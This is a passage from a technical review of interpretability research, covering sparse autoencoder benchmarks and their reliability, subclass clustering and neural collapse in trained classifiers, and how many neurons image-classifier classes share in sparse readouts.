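No SAE design had an F1 above about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear readouts with the correct labels, and these averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common factors, so the information was in the activations and could be read out linearly. They attribute the SAEs' shortfall to the SAEs and their training, not to a failure of the linear representation hypothesis.

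That seems right about linearity, but an SAE's objective doesn't necessarily reward a perfect score on these data. Dorrell's condition rules out atoms that are active only when another atom is, and SynthSAEBench has more than 10,000 factors of that kind. The objective also rewards mixing factors when the dictionary has only a quarter as many atoms as there are factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that mixing is rewarded in this case, and say that recovering clean factors with too few atoms is the problem they want new designs to solve.

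The Matching Pursuit result comes from how this SAE chooses atoms. It takes the atom whose dot product with the activation is largest, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 factors and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the factors overlap more, and the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more even though its matching and F1 scores fell.

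It was evidently fitting the overlaps. By a rough estimate, 25 atoms picked one after another from 4,096 random ones can reconstruct about half or more of a pure noise vector in 256 dimensions, but less than a quarter of one in 1,536 dimensions. In a space with few dimensions, a flexible enough choice of atoms can reconstruct almost anything, including activations whose factors are not in the dictionary.

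### Conflicting rankings

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and found nearly the opposite order. Their score is the average similarity between factors and atoms when each takes its best match, without requiring different partners:

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
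| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train an ordinary TopK SAE, so TopK's first place doesn't contradict the benchmark's own ranking. The two rankings do disagree about Matryoshka, which comes first in one and last in the other.

The difference in scoring cannot be the whole explanation. If Korznikov and colleagues averaged over atoms, their score is more lenient, because letting atoms share a partner can only raise it. Yet SAEs trained to the benchmark's recipe get 0.56 to 0.79 on the stricter score. If they averaged over factors, their dictionaries must have been much larger than 4,096 atoms, because with that many, each atom would have to stand for four factors and the score could not have reached 0.825. Either way, the two groups trained quite different SAEs but gave them the same names.

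Training details could account for much of this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data. They also gave Matryoshka a special loss term to revive atoms that had stopped activating, which helped considerably at low L0. So I would not conclude from either ranking that one design is generally better.

The data matter too. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated activations in 768 dimensions with 60 independent factors active on average, and varied both the number of factors and how unequal their frequencies were. Each dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were factors. With equal frequencies, the average similarity between paired atoms and factors was:

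| Number of factors | 3,072 | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Here TopK fails before the older ReLU design does, so its near-perfect result in 100 dimensions doesn't carry over even to other data whose factors are independent and equally common. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity explains why some synthetic studies report success and others failure, but nobody knows which setting is closest to a real network.

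They then replaced the encoder with sparse coding and made two additions. Before each update of the dictionary, the method re-estimates the strengths of the chosen atoms without the L1 penalty. It also penalises pairs of very similar atoms that are active on the same input. This recovered the factors almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the activations had contained enough information to recover them.

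Solving for the coefficients after training did not help much when the SAE had learned the wrong dictionary. This was the case for TopK with 12,288 factors, where the correlation between the SAE's coefficients and the true ones stayed at 0.02. For the ReLU SAE with 3,072 factors, the same step raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.98.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the Matching Pursuit result as a sign that more expressive encoders easily overfit. Sparse coding complicates this reading, because it is more expressive than a one-step encoder and did not overfit here. But the factors were independent and the dictionary had the right size, and neither is true of SynthSAEBench.

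Choi and colleagues also compared dictionaries from repeated training runs. Methods whose runs agreed more tended to find the true factors, with a correlation of 0.90. When sparse factors exist, agreement between runs is therefore a useful sign that a method has found them.

### The wrong number of active atoms

Korznikov and colleagues could give their SAEs the right L0 because they had chosen it themselves. Nobody knows the right value for a real network, and researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and smaller errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that this choice also changes which factors an SAE finds.

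Their smallest experiment used five factors at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first factor tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away by mixing a little of the first factor into the atoms for each of the other four. In a version where the first factor tended to be absent when the others were present, their atoms picked up a negative amount of it.

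Both signs make sense if the atoms compensate for factors that the code leaves out. Suppose the offset already supplies the average amount of "wheel", say 0.4, and the code for a picture with a window is too sparse to include a wheel atom. If 60% of pictures with windows also have wheels, the best guess for the wheel part is 0.6, and tilting the window atom towards "wheel" supplies the missing 0.2. If only 20% have wheels, the best tilt is −0.2.

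In a larger experiment with 50 factors and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with the correct dictionary, both at an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct dictionary had 4.88. Many papers compare SAE designs by their error at a given L0, which in this case would rank the trained SAE above the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

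Setting L0 too high also produced mixed atoms, but many atoms were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every atom was affected at 5. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training found the right factors, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. The scores from Korznikov and colleagues on SynthSAEBench fit this pattern, since the true L0 was 34 and all four designs did better at 100 than at 20.

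Mixed atoms share components, so they overlap more with each other. In the experiment with 50 factors, the average overlap between atoms was smallest at the true L0, which suggests a way to check L0 without knowing the factors. On SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of about 200 also did best on a separate test of how well a few atoms can be used to predict labelled properties of a text. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100.

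This is decent evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it does not show that these models use about 200 factors per token. On one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changed across a wide range of higher L0 values, so the test is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the right one. At an L0 of 750, some atoms appeared to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single value that suits every atom.

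### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Researchers have to judge SAEs trained on real language models by indirect scores, many of which are collected in a suite called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether some of these scores are higher for SAEs that are closer to the true factors. The comparison included 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately broken ones, and an oracle whose atoms and coefficients were exactly right for the 4,096 most common factors.

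Chanin could test three kinds of score this way:

- Sparse probing predicts a property from a few atoms. With 16 atoms, its rank correlation with the matching score across the trained SAEs was 0.49 for single factors and 0.87 for combinations of factors. But for single factors nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate, which leaves little room to tell good ones from very good ones.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the atoms most important for recognising one class and checks that related classes suffer less. At its usual setting of 10 atoms, the correlation was −0.03.
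- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a coincidence, such as gender as a clue to profession, and removes the atoms most associated with it. The correlation was 0.65 when it removed 10 atoms and −0.64 when it removed 500. Even with 10, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

A score that ranks the right answer below a third of the imperfect ones is hard to defend, and Chanin recommends dropping the last two scores. With 500 atoms removed, both also got worse as SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained for longer.

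Chanin also applied two of the broken controls to a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One shuffled the atoms, so every coefficient was paired with the wrong direction. The other had random weights and the same L0 as the original. The description score in the table is the kind Heap and colleagues used. The editing score measures whether changing the code can alter one fact about, say, a city without changing other facts.

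| | Original SAE | Shuffled atoms | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Editing score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling does not change the first two scores because they use only the coefficients. A high description score can therefore support a claim about when an atom is active, but not a claim that the network uses the atom's direction for that factor. The random SAE also scores 0.744 on sparse probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so an above-chance score does not by itself show that an SAE has learned the factors. Korznikov and colleagues give the same warning using partly random SAEs on real models.

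## Clusters within and between classes in trained classifiers

Researchers can't choose the factors behind real photographs, but they can know some of the subclasses in advance, because some datasets have labels at two levels. They can train a classifier on the broad labels alone, then use the narrow ones to check whether its activations separate the subclasses anyway. CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs, has 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. The flowers class, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

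Carbonnelle used such labels to test a version of the natural clustering prior with three parts:

- natural images form many clusters;
- each class contains several clusters;
- each cluster contains images from only one class.

Earlier statements of the prior already included the third part, and Carbonnelle added the second. The second part suggests why finding clusters that the labels don't distinguish could help a classifier. If roses and sunflowers form two clusters, an image that falls in the gap between them may not be a flower, but a classifier that treats all flowers as one cluster would probably classify it as a flower.

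### Subclass separation and test accuracy

Carbonnelle measured the separation of subclasses in five ways:

- Interpolation: blend two images of one broad class and record how far the predicted probability of that class drops along the way. The drop should be smaller if both images come from the same subclass.
- Neuron selectivity: take the difference between a neuron's mean value for a subclass and its mean for the rest of the broad class, and divide it by the sum of the two standard deviations. Only the 30 most selective neurons count for each subclass.
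- Layer silhouette: compare the distances between activations within a subclass with the distances to other subclasses.
- Neuron spread: divide the standard deviation of a neuron's values within a class by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
- Layer spread: compute the same ratio for the distances between activations in a layer.

The two spread measures need no subclass labels, so they also work on classifiers trained with ordinary labels.

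Carbonnelle trained more than 500 classifiers, varying eight settings such as learning rate, depth and data augmentation. The classifiers all fitted their training images almost perfectly but differed in test accuracy. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the classifiers matched their ranking by test accuracy, using a Kendall coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. Carbonnelle computed the coefficient for one setting at a time and averaged the results. The last row shows the best of four "sharpness" measures, which estimate how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

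| | CIFAR-100, 20 broad labels | CIFAR-100, 100 labels | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.48 | – | – |
| Neuron selectivity | 0.71 | – | – |
| Layer silhouette | 0.70 | – | – |
| Neuron spread | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Layer spread | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Classifiers that separate subclasses better evidently tend to generalise better. Even a single neuron per subclass gave a coefficient of 0.69. In one classifier, a neuron gradually came to separate rockets from the rest of their broad class, as if it had been trained on that label. However, few subclasses had such a neuron.

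These coefficients are probably slightly inflated, because Carbonnelle chose some details of the measures by how well they correlated with test accuracy. The spread measures have the highest coefficients but the weakest link to clustering, since a class can be widely spread without forming clusters. The correlation also does not show that separating subclasses causes better generalisation, because a network with richer features might do both. Carbonnelle acknowledges that the case for causality is informal, and looked for a mechanism.

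### How neurons come to favour some clusters

Carbonnelle trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on artificial data with known clusters. Each input is a list of 500 numbers and belongs to one of 30 clusters, which are split evenly between two classes. Each cluster has its own five positions where the number is 1 instead of 0, and every number also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The network reached a test accuracy of 96.1%.

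Finding the clusters helps here because summing fewer positions adds less noise. A linear classifier can only add up the 75 positions of one class and subtract the 75 of the other, which gives a signal of 5 against noise of about 4.9, or roughly 85% accuracy. A neuron that adds up the five positions of a single cluster has the same signal with noise of only 0.9.

Carbonnelle tracked each cluster's average input to individual neurons (the value before the ReLU) during training. In each neuron, clusters of the same class drew apart as initially high averages rose and initially low ones fell. The thesis calls this a winner-take-most mechanism. Some neurons came to separate clusters of the same class more strongly than clusters of different classes. The same thing happened with handwritten digits when the labels were only "0 to 4" and "5 to 9".

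The falling clusters are puzzling, because raising the neuron's output would have helped to classify them. Carbonnelle suggests this explanation:

1. The network soon classifies typical examples correctly. Most of the remaining loss then comes from examples whose noise makes them resemble the other class, and these push the weights the opposite way.
2. ReLU blocks the training signal from any example that leaves the neuron at zero. A cluster that often activates the neuron can resist the push, while a cluster that rarely does loses out.
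3. Neurons start from different random weights, so a cluster that loses in one neuron can win in another.

Removing ReLU, using a single hidden neuron or cutting the noise to 0.1 each stopped the mechanism, and accuracy fell to 80–84%. The low-noise result is the most interesting for natural clustering because less noise makes the clusters in the data more distinct, yet the neurons no longer separated clusters of the same class. Distinct clusters in the data are therefore not enough to make the network separate them. It did so when the classification task was too hard otherwise.

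Another experiment used only 1,500 training examples, which gave 81% accuracy. Training first on the same clusters, with each cluster assigned to a class at random, raised accuracy to 88%. The network's learning about the clusters helped it with a new task that had different classes, which is a form of sharing between tasks. The experiment can't show factors shared between clusters, though, because no two clusters have a position in common.

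### Neural collapse

On the photographs, most of Carbonnelle's measures rose from layer to layer, but the two spread measures dropped sharply just before the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, had described a more extreme version of this drop. They trained 480 image classifiers, with three architectures and seven datasets, and kept going long after the training error had reached zero. Four things happened to the activations in the last layer before the output:

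- the activations of each class shrank towards their mean;
- the class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from each other;
- the output weights for each class lined up with its mean;
- the classifier's decision became the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

In what Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse, three class means end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from their centre, is −1/(C − 1).

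To measure the shrinking, write h for an activation, μ_c for the mean of its class and μ for the overall mean. Then

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples

Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over all classes

and the measure is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where † marks the pseudoinverse. This is roughly the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, averaged over the directions in which the class means differ. For two classes centred at −1 and 1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.01/1/2 = 0.005.

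The pseudoinverse leaves out every direction in which the class means don't differ. With ten classes, the measure covers at most nine of several hundred directions, so a network could score close to zero and still have plenty of variation within its classes.

The average angle between class means can also mislead. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that if K vectors of equal length sum to zero, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(K − 1). Subtracting the overall mean makes the class means sum to zero, so this average is not evidence of learning. The objection does not undermine Papyan and colleagues' result, because they also measured how much the angles vary from pair to pair.

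Taken literally, neural collapse means that each class forms a single cluster, which contradicts the second part of Carbonnelle's prior, at least in the last layer. This would match the cross-entropy theorem's assumption of one cluster per class, but it would also remove the variation within classes that the theorem requires.

Most theory explains collapse by treating each activation as a free variable that training can place anywhere. The best arrangement then depends only on the labels and the loss, not on the images. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) cites a proof that collapse is optimal for cross-entropy with balanced classes, but notes that standard training does not enforce it. Wu and Mondelli (2025) take the data into account in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*. They prove that in a three-layer network, the variation within classes is close to zero wherever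 the loss and its gradient are small, and how close depends on how small they are.

### Ten classes from five labels

In theories with free activations, two images with the same label end up at the same point, whatever they show. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by giving different classes the same label. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the standard measures showed collapse.

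Each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. To find out how much information was left, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them in two with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the full activations, using the ten groups as labels. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The small clusters were still visible after 1,000 rounds of training.

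t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are, but the final test does not depend on the picture, since groups that didn't match the real classes would have given a poor classifier. The procedure did need two hints, namely that each merged class had two parts and which group was which class. The second is worth little, as it amounts to five yes-or-no choices.

These small clusters are evidence that the network distinguishes dogs from airplanes, but not that its output depends on the distinction, since both get the same label. The pairs were arbitrary, and dogs and airplanes have almost nothing in common, so the network probably had to detect each separately in earlier layers, and some of that difference remained in later ones.

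Subclasses separated only partially within the official broad classes of CIFAR-100, which are a fairer test because their members resemble each other. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, but bicycles and motorcycles stayed apart from buses, trains and pickup trucks. The 100 subclasses separated much more clearly when Yang and colleagues grouped them at random instead. Whether the second part of Carbonnelle's prior holds therefore seems to depend on how different the subclasses look.

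Labels alone can separate activations. In the opposite manipulation, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so nothing in the images distinguished the two halves. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters, one for each original class. Later the two halves of each class separated too, though they stayed closer to each other than to any other cluster. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhu and co-workers in which classifiers collapsed even with random labels.

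Training can therefore produce a separate cluster for almost any label, so clusters that don't correspond to labels are much better evidence about the data. They also appear less consistently across networks. Yang and colleagues found them in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, and they were more pronounced with some learning rates and weight penalties than with others.

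### Collapse in larger image models

Complete collapse seems to occur mainly on small, easy datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes how widely the 2020 measurements by Papyan and colleagues ranged. The within-to-between ratio ended near 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet, even though they had reduced ImageNet to 600 images per class. In the ImageNet networks, activations therefore varied more within a class than the class means varied from each other.

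Classes can still be distinguishable when the ratio is that high. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that the ratio mostly stayed above 1 in networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The classes could still be told apart using only the signs of the activation values, provided the network was wide and deep enough. Small differences in many dimensions can add up to a clear separation.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a much larger model, trained on 952,000 classes to match photographs of organisms with text giving their taxonomic names. After extensive training, differences within a species remained, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this to the text already containing the hierarchy of species and to the classes far outnumbering the dimensions. The symmetrical arrangement in collapse also needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes, so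 the model couldn't have reached it. The standard measure of collapse leaves out variation in such directions, so a low score would not have ruled out these differences within species.

### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The correct class for a piece of text is the token that comes next. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which collapse is expected, and language models meet none of them. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, training stops long before the error reaches zero, and the same text can continue in different ways. For example, in the children's stories used in the paper, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three-quarters of the time.

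Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, with up to 205 million parameters, and found that variation within classes fell as the models grew. But their measure divides the within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, while the usual measure divides by the square. If the means lie further apart in wider models, their measure falls even when the ratio of variances doesn't change. Abrahao found that a measure of this kind had produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of his own work, so part of Wu and Papyan's trend may have the same cause.

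Abrahao instead divided the total variance of activations near the output into three parts, in 14 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts that precede the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variance. Differences between tokens in the same broad category accounted for 4–13%, and differences between ten broad categories for only 4–12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where differences between categories accounted for 28%. There was no consistent trend with model size.

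Much of even that small share may be an artifact of the method, because Abrahao found the categories with k-means, which divides any data into groups. He also applied k-means to random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real token means but no linguistic structure. Measured relative to shuffled groupings, the real categories were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as the Gaussian ones. This test is strict, because real categories contribute to the covariance used to generate the random points, but the result gives little support to claims that tokens form sharply separated clusters.

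He also proves that some of the spread is necessary. Take a category of two tokens, a and b. The model's preference for a over b depends on u · h, where h is the activation and u is the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If the right choice depends on the context, u · h has to vary, and so does h. For a category of this kind,

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²,

where D is the variance of h within the category, q the average probability of a, I the information that the context gives about the choice, and R an upper limit on the length of u.

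This rules out a collapse to one point per category, but not to one point per token, because two tight clusters, one for a and one for b, would satisfy the inequality. The theorem therefore does not explain the largest share of the variation, which is among contexts with the same next token. That variation more likely arises because an activation has to encode the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and these differ between contexts even when the same token follows.

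### Separate clusters built from shared factors

Well-separated clusters are compatible with shared factors. Suppose a network has one direction for each of two colours and four shapes, all of length one and at right angles, and represents an object as the sum of its colour and its shape. The eight kinds of object then form eight separate clusters, and the dot product of two activations counts the attributes they share:

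| | Red circle | Red square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As with the wheels and windows, k-means codes would not show the shared directions, which appear instead in the arrangement of the eight centroids. Under complete collapse, by contrast, a red circle would be no closer to a red square than to a blue star.

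Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on an artificial language of this kind. Each input gave a shade of colour, a variety of shape and an identifying number, and the label combined the colour and shape, as in "red circle". Under the loss, "red circle" and "red square" were as different as any other two labels. Early in training, the similarities between activations nevertheless followed the number of shared attributes, in some models almost perfectly. After thousands of passes through the same 800 examples, the activations moved towards the symmetrical arrangement. The largest models showed the early structure most strongly and later came closest to the symmetrical arrangement, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the early structure.

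A simpler model that adds up word vectors did the same, and the reason is easier to see in that model. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four labels, so the first training steps change their vectors in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues prove that the first step tends to favour shared attributes, under some conditions on the starting weights. Without the rule that rescales every activation to length one, the simpler model kept the shared structure permanently. Both versions used the same data and labels, so comparing them tests the remaining influence, the objective.

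Large language models probably never reach the late stage, because they see most of their text only once or a few times. In Abrahao's measurements, the share of variance between broad categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5–7%, but then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. Zhao and colleagues found that shared structure can remain visible in earlier layers after the last layer has lost it. A network may therefore have used shared factors to compute its last layer even if that layer has collapsed.

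A linear readout on a collapsed layer can't show whether colour has its own direction either. A flat boundary can divide the corners of a tetrahedron, or of its higher-dimensional versions, in any way. A readout for "red" would therefore succeed on the eight collapsed clusters, but so would one for any set of four labels. A better check is to train the readout on circles, squares and triangles and test it on stars. If colour has its own direction, the readout should recognise red stars. If the clusters have fully collapsed, it will give red and blue stars exactly the same value.

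## Factors shared between classes in image classifiers

In most image classifiers, the step from the last activation to the classes is a weighted sum. If z lists the strengths of the factors in an image, the score of class c is

score_c = b_c + Σ W_cj z_j, summed over all factors j,

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The weights W form a table with one row per class and one column per factor. The number of non-zero weights in a row is the number of factors the class needs, and the number in a column is the number of classes that use the factor.

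The code is sparse if few of the strengths z_j are non-zero for any one image, and the readout is sparse if few weights are non-zero for any one class. Either can be sparse without the other. Each image might contain only 10 of 1,000 factors while every class gives some weight to all 1,000, or each image might contain all 1,000 to some degree while every class depends on only 10. SAEs assume a sparse code, whereas Lachapelle and colleagues' identifiability proof assumes a sparse readout.

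Most studies that count weights this way treat each neuron in the layer before the output as a factor. But neurons can be polysemantic, so the number of neurons may not equal the number of factors.

### Removing weights from a trained classifier

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network fixed and fitted a new final layer to its activations. They minimised

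classification loss + λ[(1 − α)‖W‖²/2 + α‖W‖₁].

This penalty is called the elastic net. Its L1 part sets some weights to exactly zero, and its squared part tends to select strongly correlated neurons together. With the L1 part alone, the new layer might use one of two near-identical wheel neurons for cars and the other for bicycles, which would hide the factor the two classes share.

Wong and colleagues started with λ so large that every weight was zero. They lowered it in steps to a thousandth of that value and recorded the accuracy at each step. On ImageNet, using only about 20 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons per class reduced accuracy only a little.

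The original layer gives weight to all 2,048. To see how much the largest weights matter, they also tested both layers with only the ten largest weights for each class, and with everything except those ten:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | All weights | Ten largest per class | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original final layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse final layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

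In the original layer, the remaining neurons were nearly as useful as the top ten, so the evidence for a class was spread across many neurons and partly duplicated. The sparse layer shows that a few activations can summarize each class, but the original classifier also relied on others.

*Line of Sight* (2025) gives a similar number for SAE atoms in a vision-language model. Adding certain directions to the model's activations steers it towards one ImageNet class and away from another. Approximations built from as few as 20 atoms steered it about as well as the original directions. This is better evidence about how many factors a class needs, because the experiment intervened on the network without retraining it. However, the chosen atoms responded to images of those classes, and some may have been class detectors that no other class uses.

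With sparse final layers, Wong and colleagues also found that a classifier confuses two classes more often if they share more neurons. One network used at least five of the same neurons for "pier" and "suspension bridge", and mistook one for the other in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other. The difference between two scores suggests why:

score_a − score_b = b_a − b_b + Σ (W_aj − W_bj) z_j.

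A neuron with the same weight for two classes doesn't help distinguish them, so the more weights the classes share, the fewer neurons the classifier can use to tell them apart. But classes that look alike would be hard to distinguish under any readout, so the correlation between shared weights and confusion fits both explanations. In over 30% of the sparse classifier's errors, the prediction was corrected by setting to zero the one neuron that most favoured the wrong class over the right one, so these errors depended on a difference between the classes' weights.

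### Fifty neurons for a thousand classes

A sparse readout can involve little sharing, because each class can have its own neurons if there are enough of them. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) therefore also limits the total number of neurons. Its SLDD-Model selects 50 neurons from a trained network and fits a sparse layer to them, with at most five weights per class on average. The method then fixes that layer and retrains the rest of the network to suit it.

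The resulting models kept 97–100% of the accuracy of a 2,048-neuron baseline on four datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, and about 96% on ImageNet. The table also includes a sparse layer without the limit of 50, from *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025). The classes-per-neuron column is derived from the other counts.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Neurons per class | Neurons in total | Classes per neuron | Accuracy |
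|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, network unchanged | 5 | 1,627 | about 3 | 58.0% |
| 50 neurons, network unchanged | 5 | 50 | about 100 | 44.8% |
| 50 neurons, network retrained | 5 | 50 | about 100 | 72.8% |

The last two rows differ only in the retraining, which added 28 percentage points. A network can evidently classify well with a few heavily shared neurons per class. There are over two million ways to choose 5 neurons from 50, more than enough to give each of the 1,000 classes a different set. But the original network was not organised this way, or the selected neurons would have worked without retraining. The design also forced classes to share neurons, since there were only 50 neurons for 1,000 classes.

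*QPM* simplifies the readout further. Each class uses exactly five neurons, all with weight 1, and no two classes use the same five. With 50 neurons, it reached 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet, again after retraining. In one such model, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four neurons and differ only in one that responds to the head. The shared neurons cancel in the difference between the two class scores, as in the score equation, so the model can confuse the breeds when something hides the head.

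Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested whether similar classes share neurons, using bird species for which people had listed attributes such as eye colour. For the 25 most similar pairs of species, the ratio of weight similarity to attribute similarity was 34% for the original final layer and 48% for *QPM*, but only 2.5% for a sparse layer on an unchanged network. That sparse layer used 809 neurons for 200 species, with five per species, so the average neuron served little more than one species. When each species has only five weights, a neuron specific to one species is probably more useful than one that two similar species share. A sparse readout can therefore hide sharing that is visible in the original readout.

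A newer version, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), explicitly requires classes to share neurons. Many pairs of classes that the original network treats as similar must have all but one of their neurons in common. After retraining, the models keep about 99% of the original accuracy. The paper acknowledges that requiring too many such pairs can make the shared neurons less reliable, if the classes don't really have that many properties in common.

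How much classes share neurons also depends on how the original network was trained. For each neuron, *QPM* measures the fraction of its total activation that comes from the class that activates it most. The PyTorch library offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the average fraction is 0.6% with the older weights and 7.4% with the newer ones. An even spread across the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. With the newer weights, a sparse layer using just 1.1 neurons per class still reached 66% accuracy.

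### Few factors per class, many per image

Schrodi and colleagues, whose classifier on 3,000 NMF atoms was described earlier, used the newer weights. An elastic net on the final layer limited each class to a few atoms, but without the selection mechanism nearly every atom still affected every image.

This is unsurprising, because an atom affects the result if its value is not zero and at least one class gives it weight. Although the readout was sparse, 20 atoms for each of 1,000 classes would give 20,000 weights, enough to cover every atom six times. The code was dense, with values that were almost never zero, because Schrodi and colleagues described each image by the cosine similarity between its activation and every atom, not by the NMF coefficients.

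The selection mechanism, which makes the code sparse too, is a gate for each atom:

g_j = max(0, s_j − o_j),

where s_j is the similarity and o_j is a learned offset that cannot be negative. As with the L1 penalty in sparse coding, weak values become zero and strong ones shrink. An elastic net on the gate's output pushes more of the values to zero.

The gate kept a larger share of the atoms on other datasets than on ImageNet. It kept an average of 51 of 1,825 atoms active per image on Places-365, a set of photographs of scenes, and 81 of 200 on the bird dataset, even though the penalty was larger there. So many atoms may have stayed active on the bird dataset because bird species have many properties in common. These counts again apply to the new classifier, not the original network.

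### Neurons that hundreds of classes use

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted reuse without training a new readout. For each image, they ranked the neurons by their contribution W_cj z_j to the predicted class c. They then added the neurons' contributions to the scores of all classes, one neuron at a time, until c had the highest score.

Suppose the prediction is "bus". The wheel neuron adds 3 to "bus" and 4 to "car", so "car" is ahead. The window neuron then adds 2 to "bus" and nothing to "car", which puts "bus" ahead 5 to 4, and the procedure stops with these two neurons. It ignores the others, even if they gave "bus" a much larger lead in the original prediction.

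| Median | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Base | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected per image | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Neurons ever selected for a class | 95 | 7 | 81 | 133 |
| Neurons that make up 80% of a class's selections | 16 | 1.5 | 11 | 23 |

These layers have between 768 and 2,048 neurons, so the numbers are small by comparison. They do not measure the sparsity of the code, because unselected neurons can be strongly active. In one ViT class, a neuron passed its activity threshold in 78% of images, but the procedure selected it in only 10%. The numbers also do not quite measure the readout, which is unchanged and dense. The procedure also starts from the known prediction and picks the neurons that favour it most, which makes short lists more likely.

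The number of classes that shared a neuron varied widely, and some neurons were selected for only a few. In ConvNeXt, one neuron was selected for at least 1% of the training images in each of 534 classes, and for at least 5% in each of 465 classes. The most reused neuron that Geng and colleagues describe in Swin met the same cut-offs in 327 and 241 classes.

Such a neuron might represent one very general factor or many unrelated ones. It might also have a large, nearly constant value. It would then act like the fixed term b_c and carry little information about the image. Measuring how much its value varies between images would show whether this is the case.

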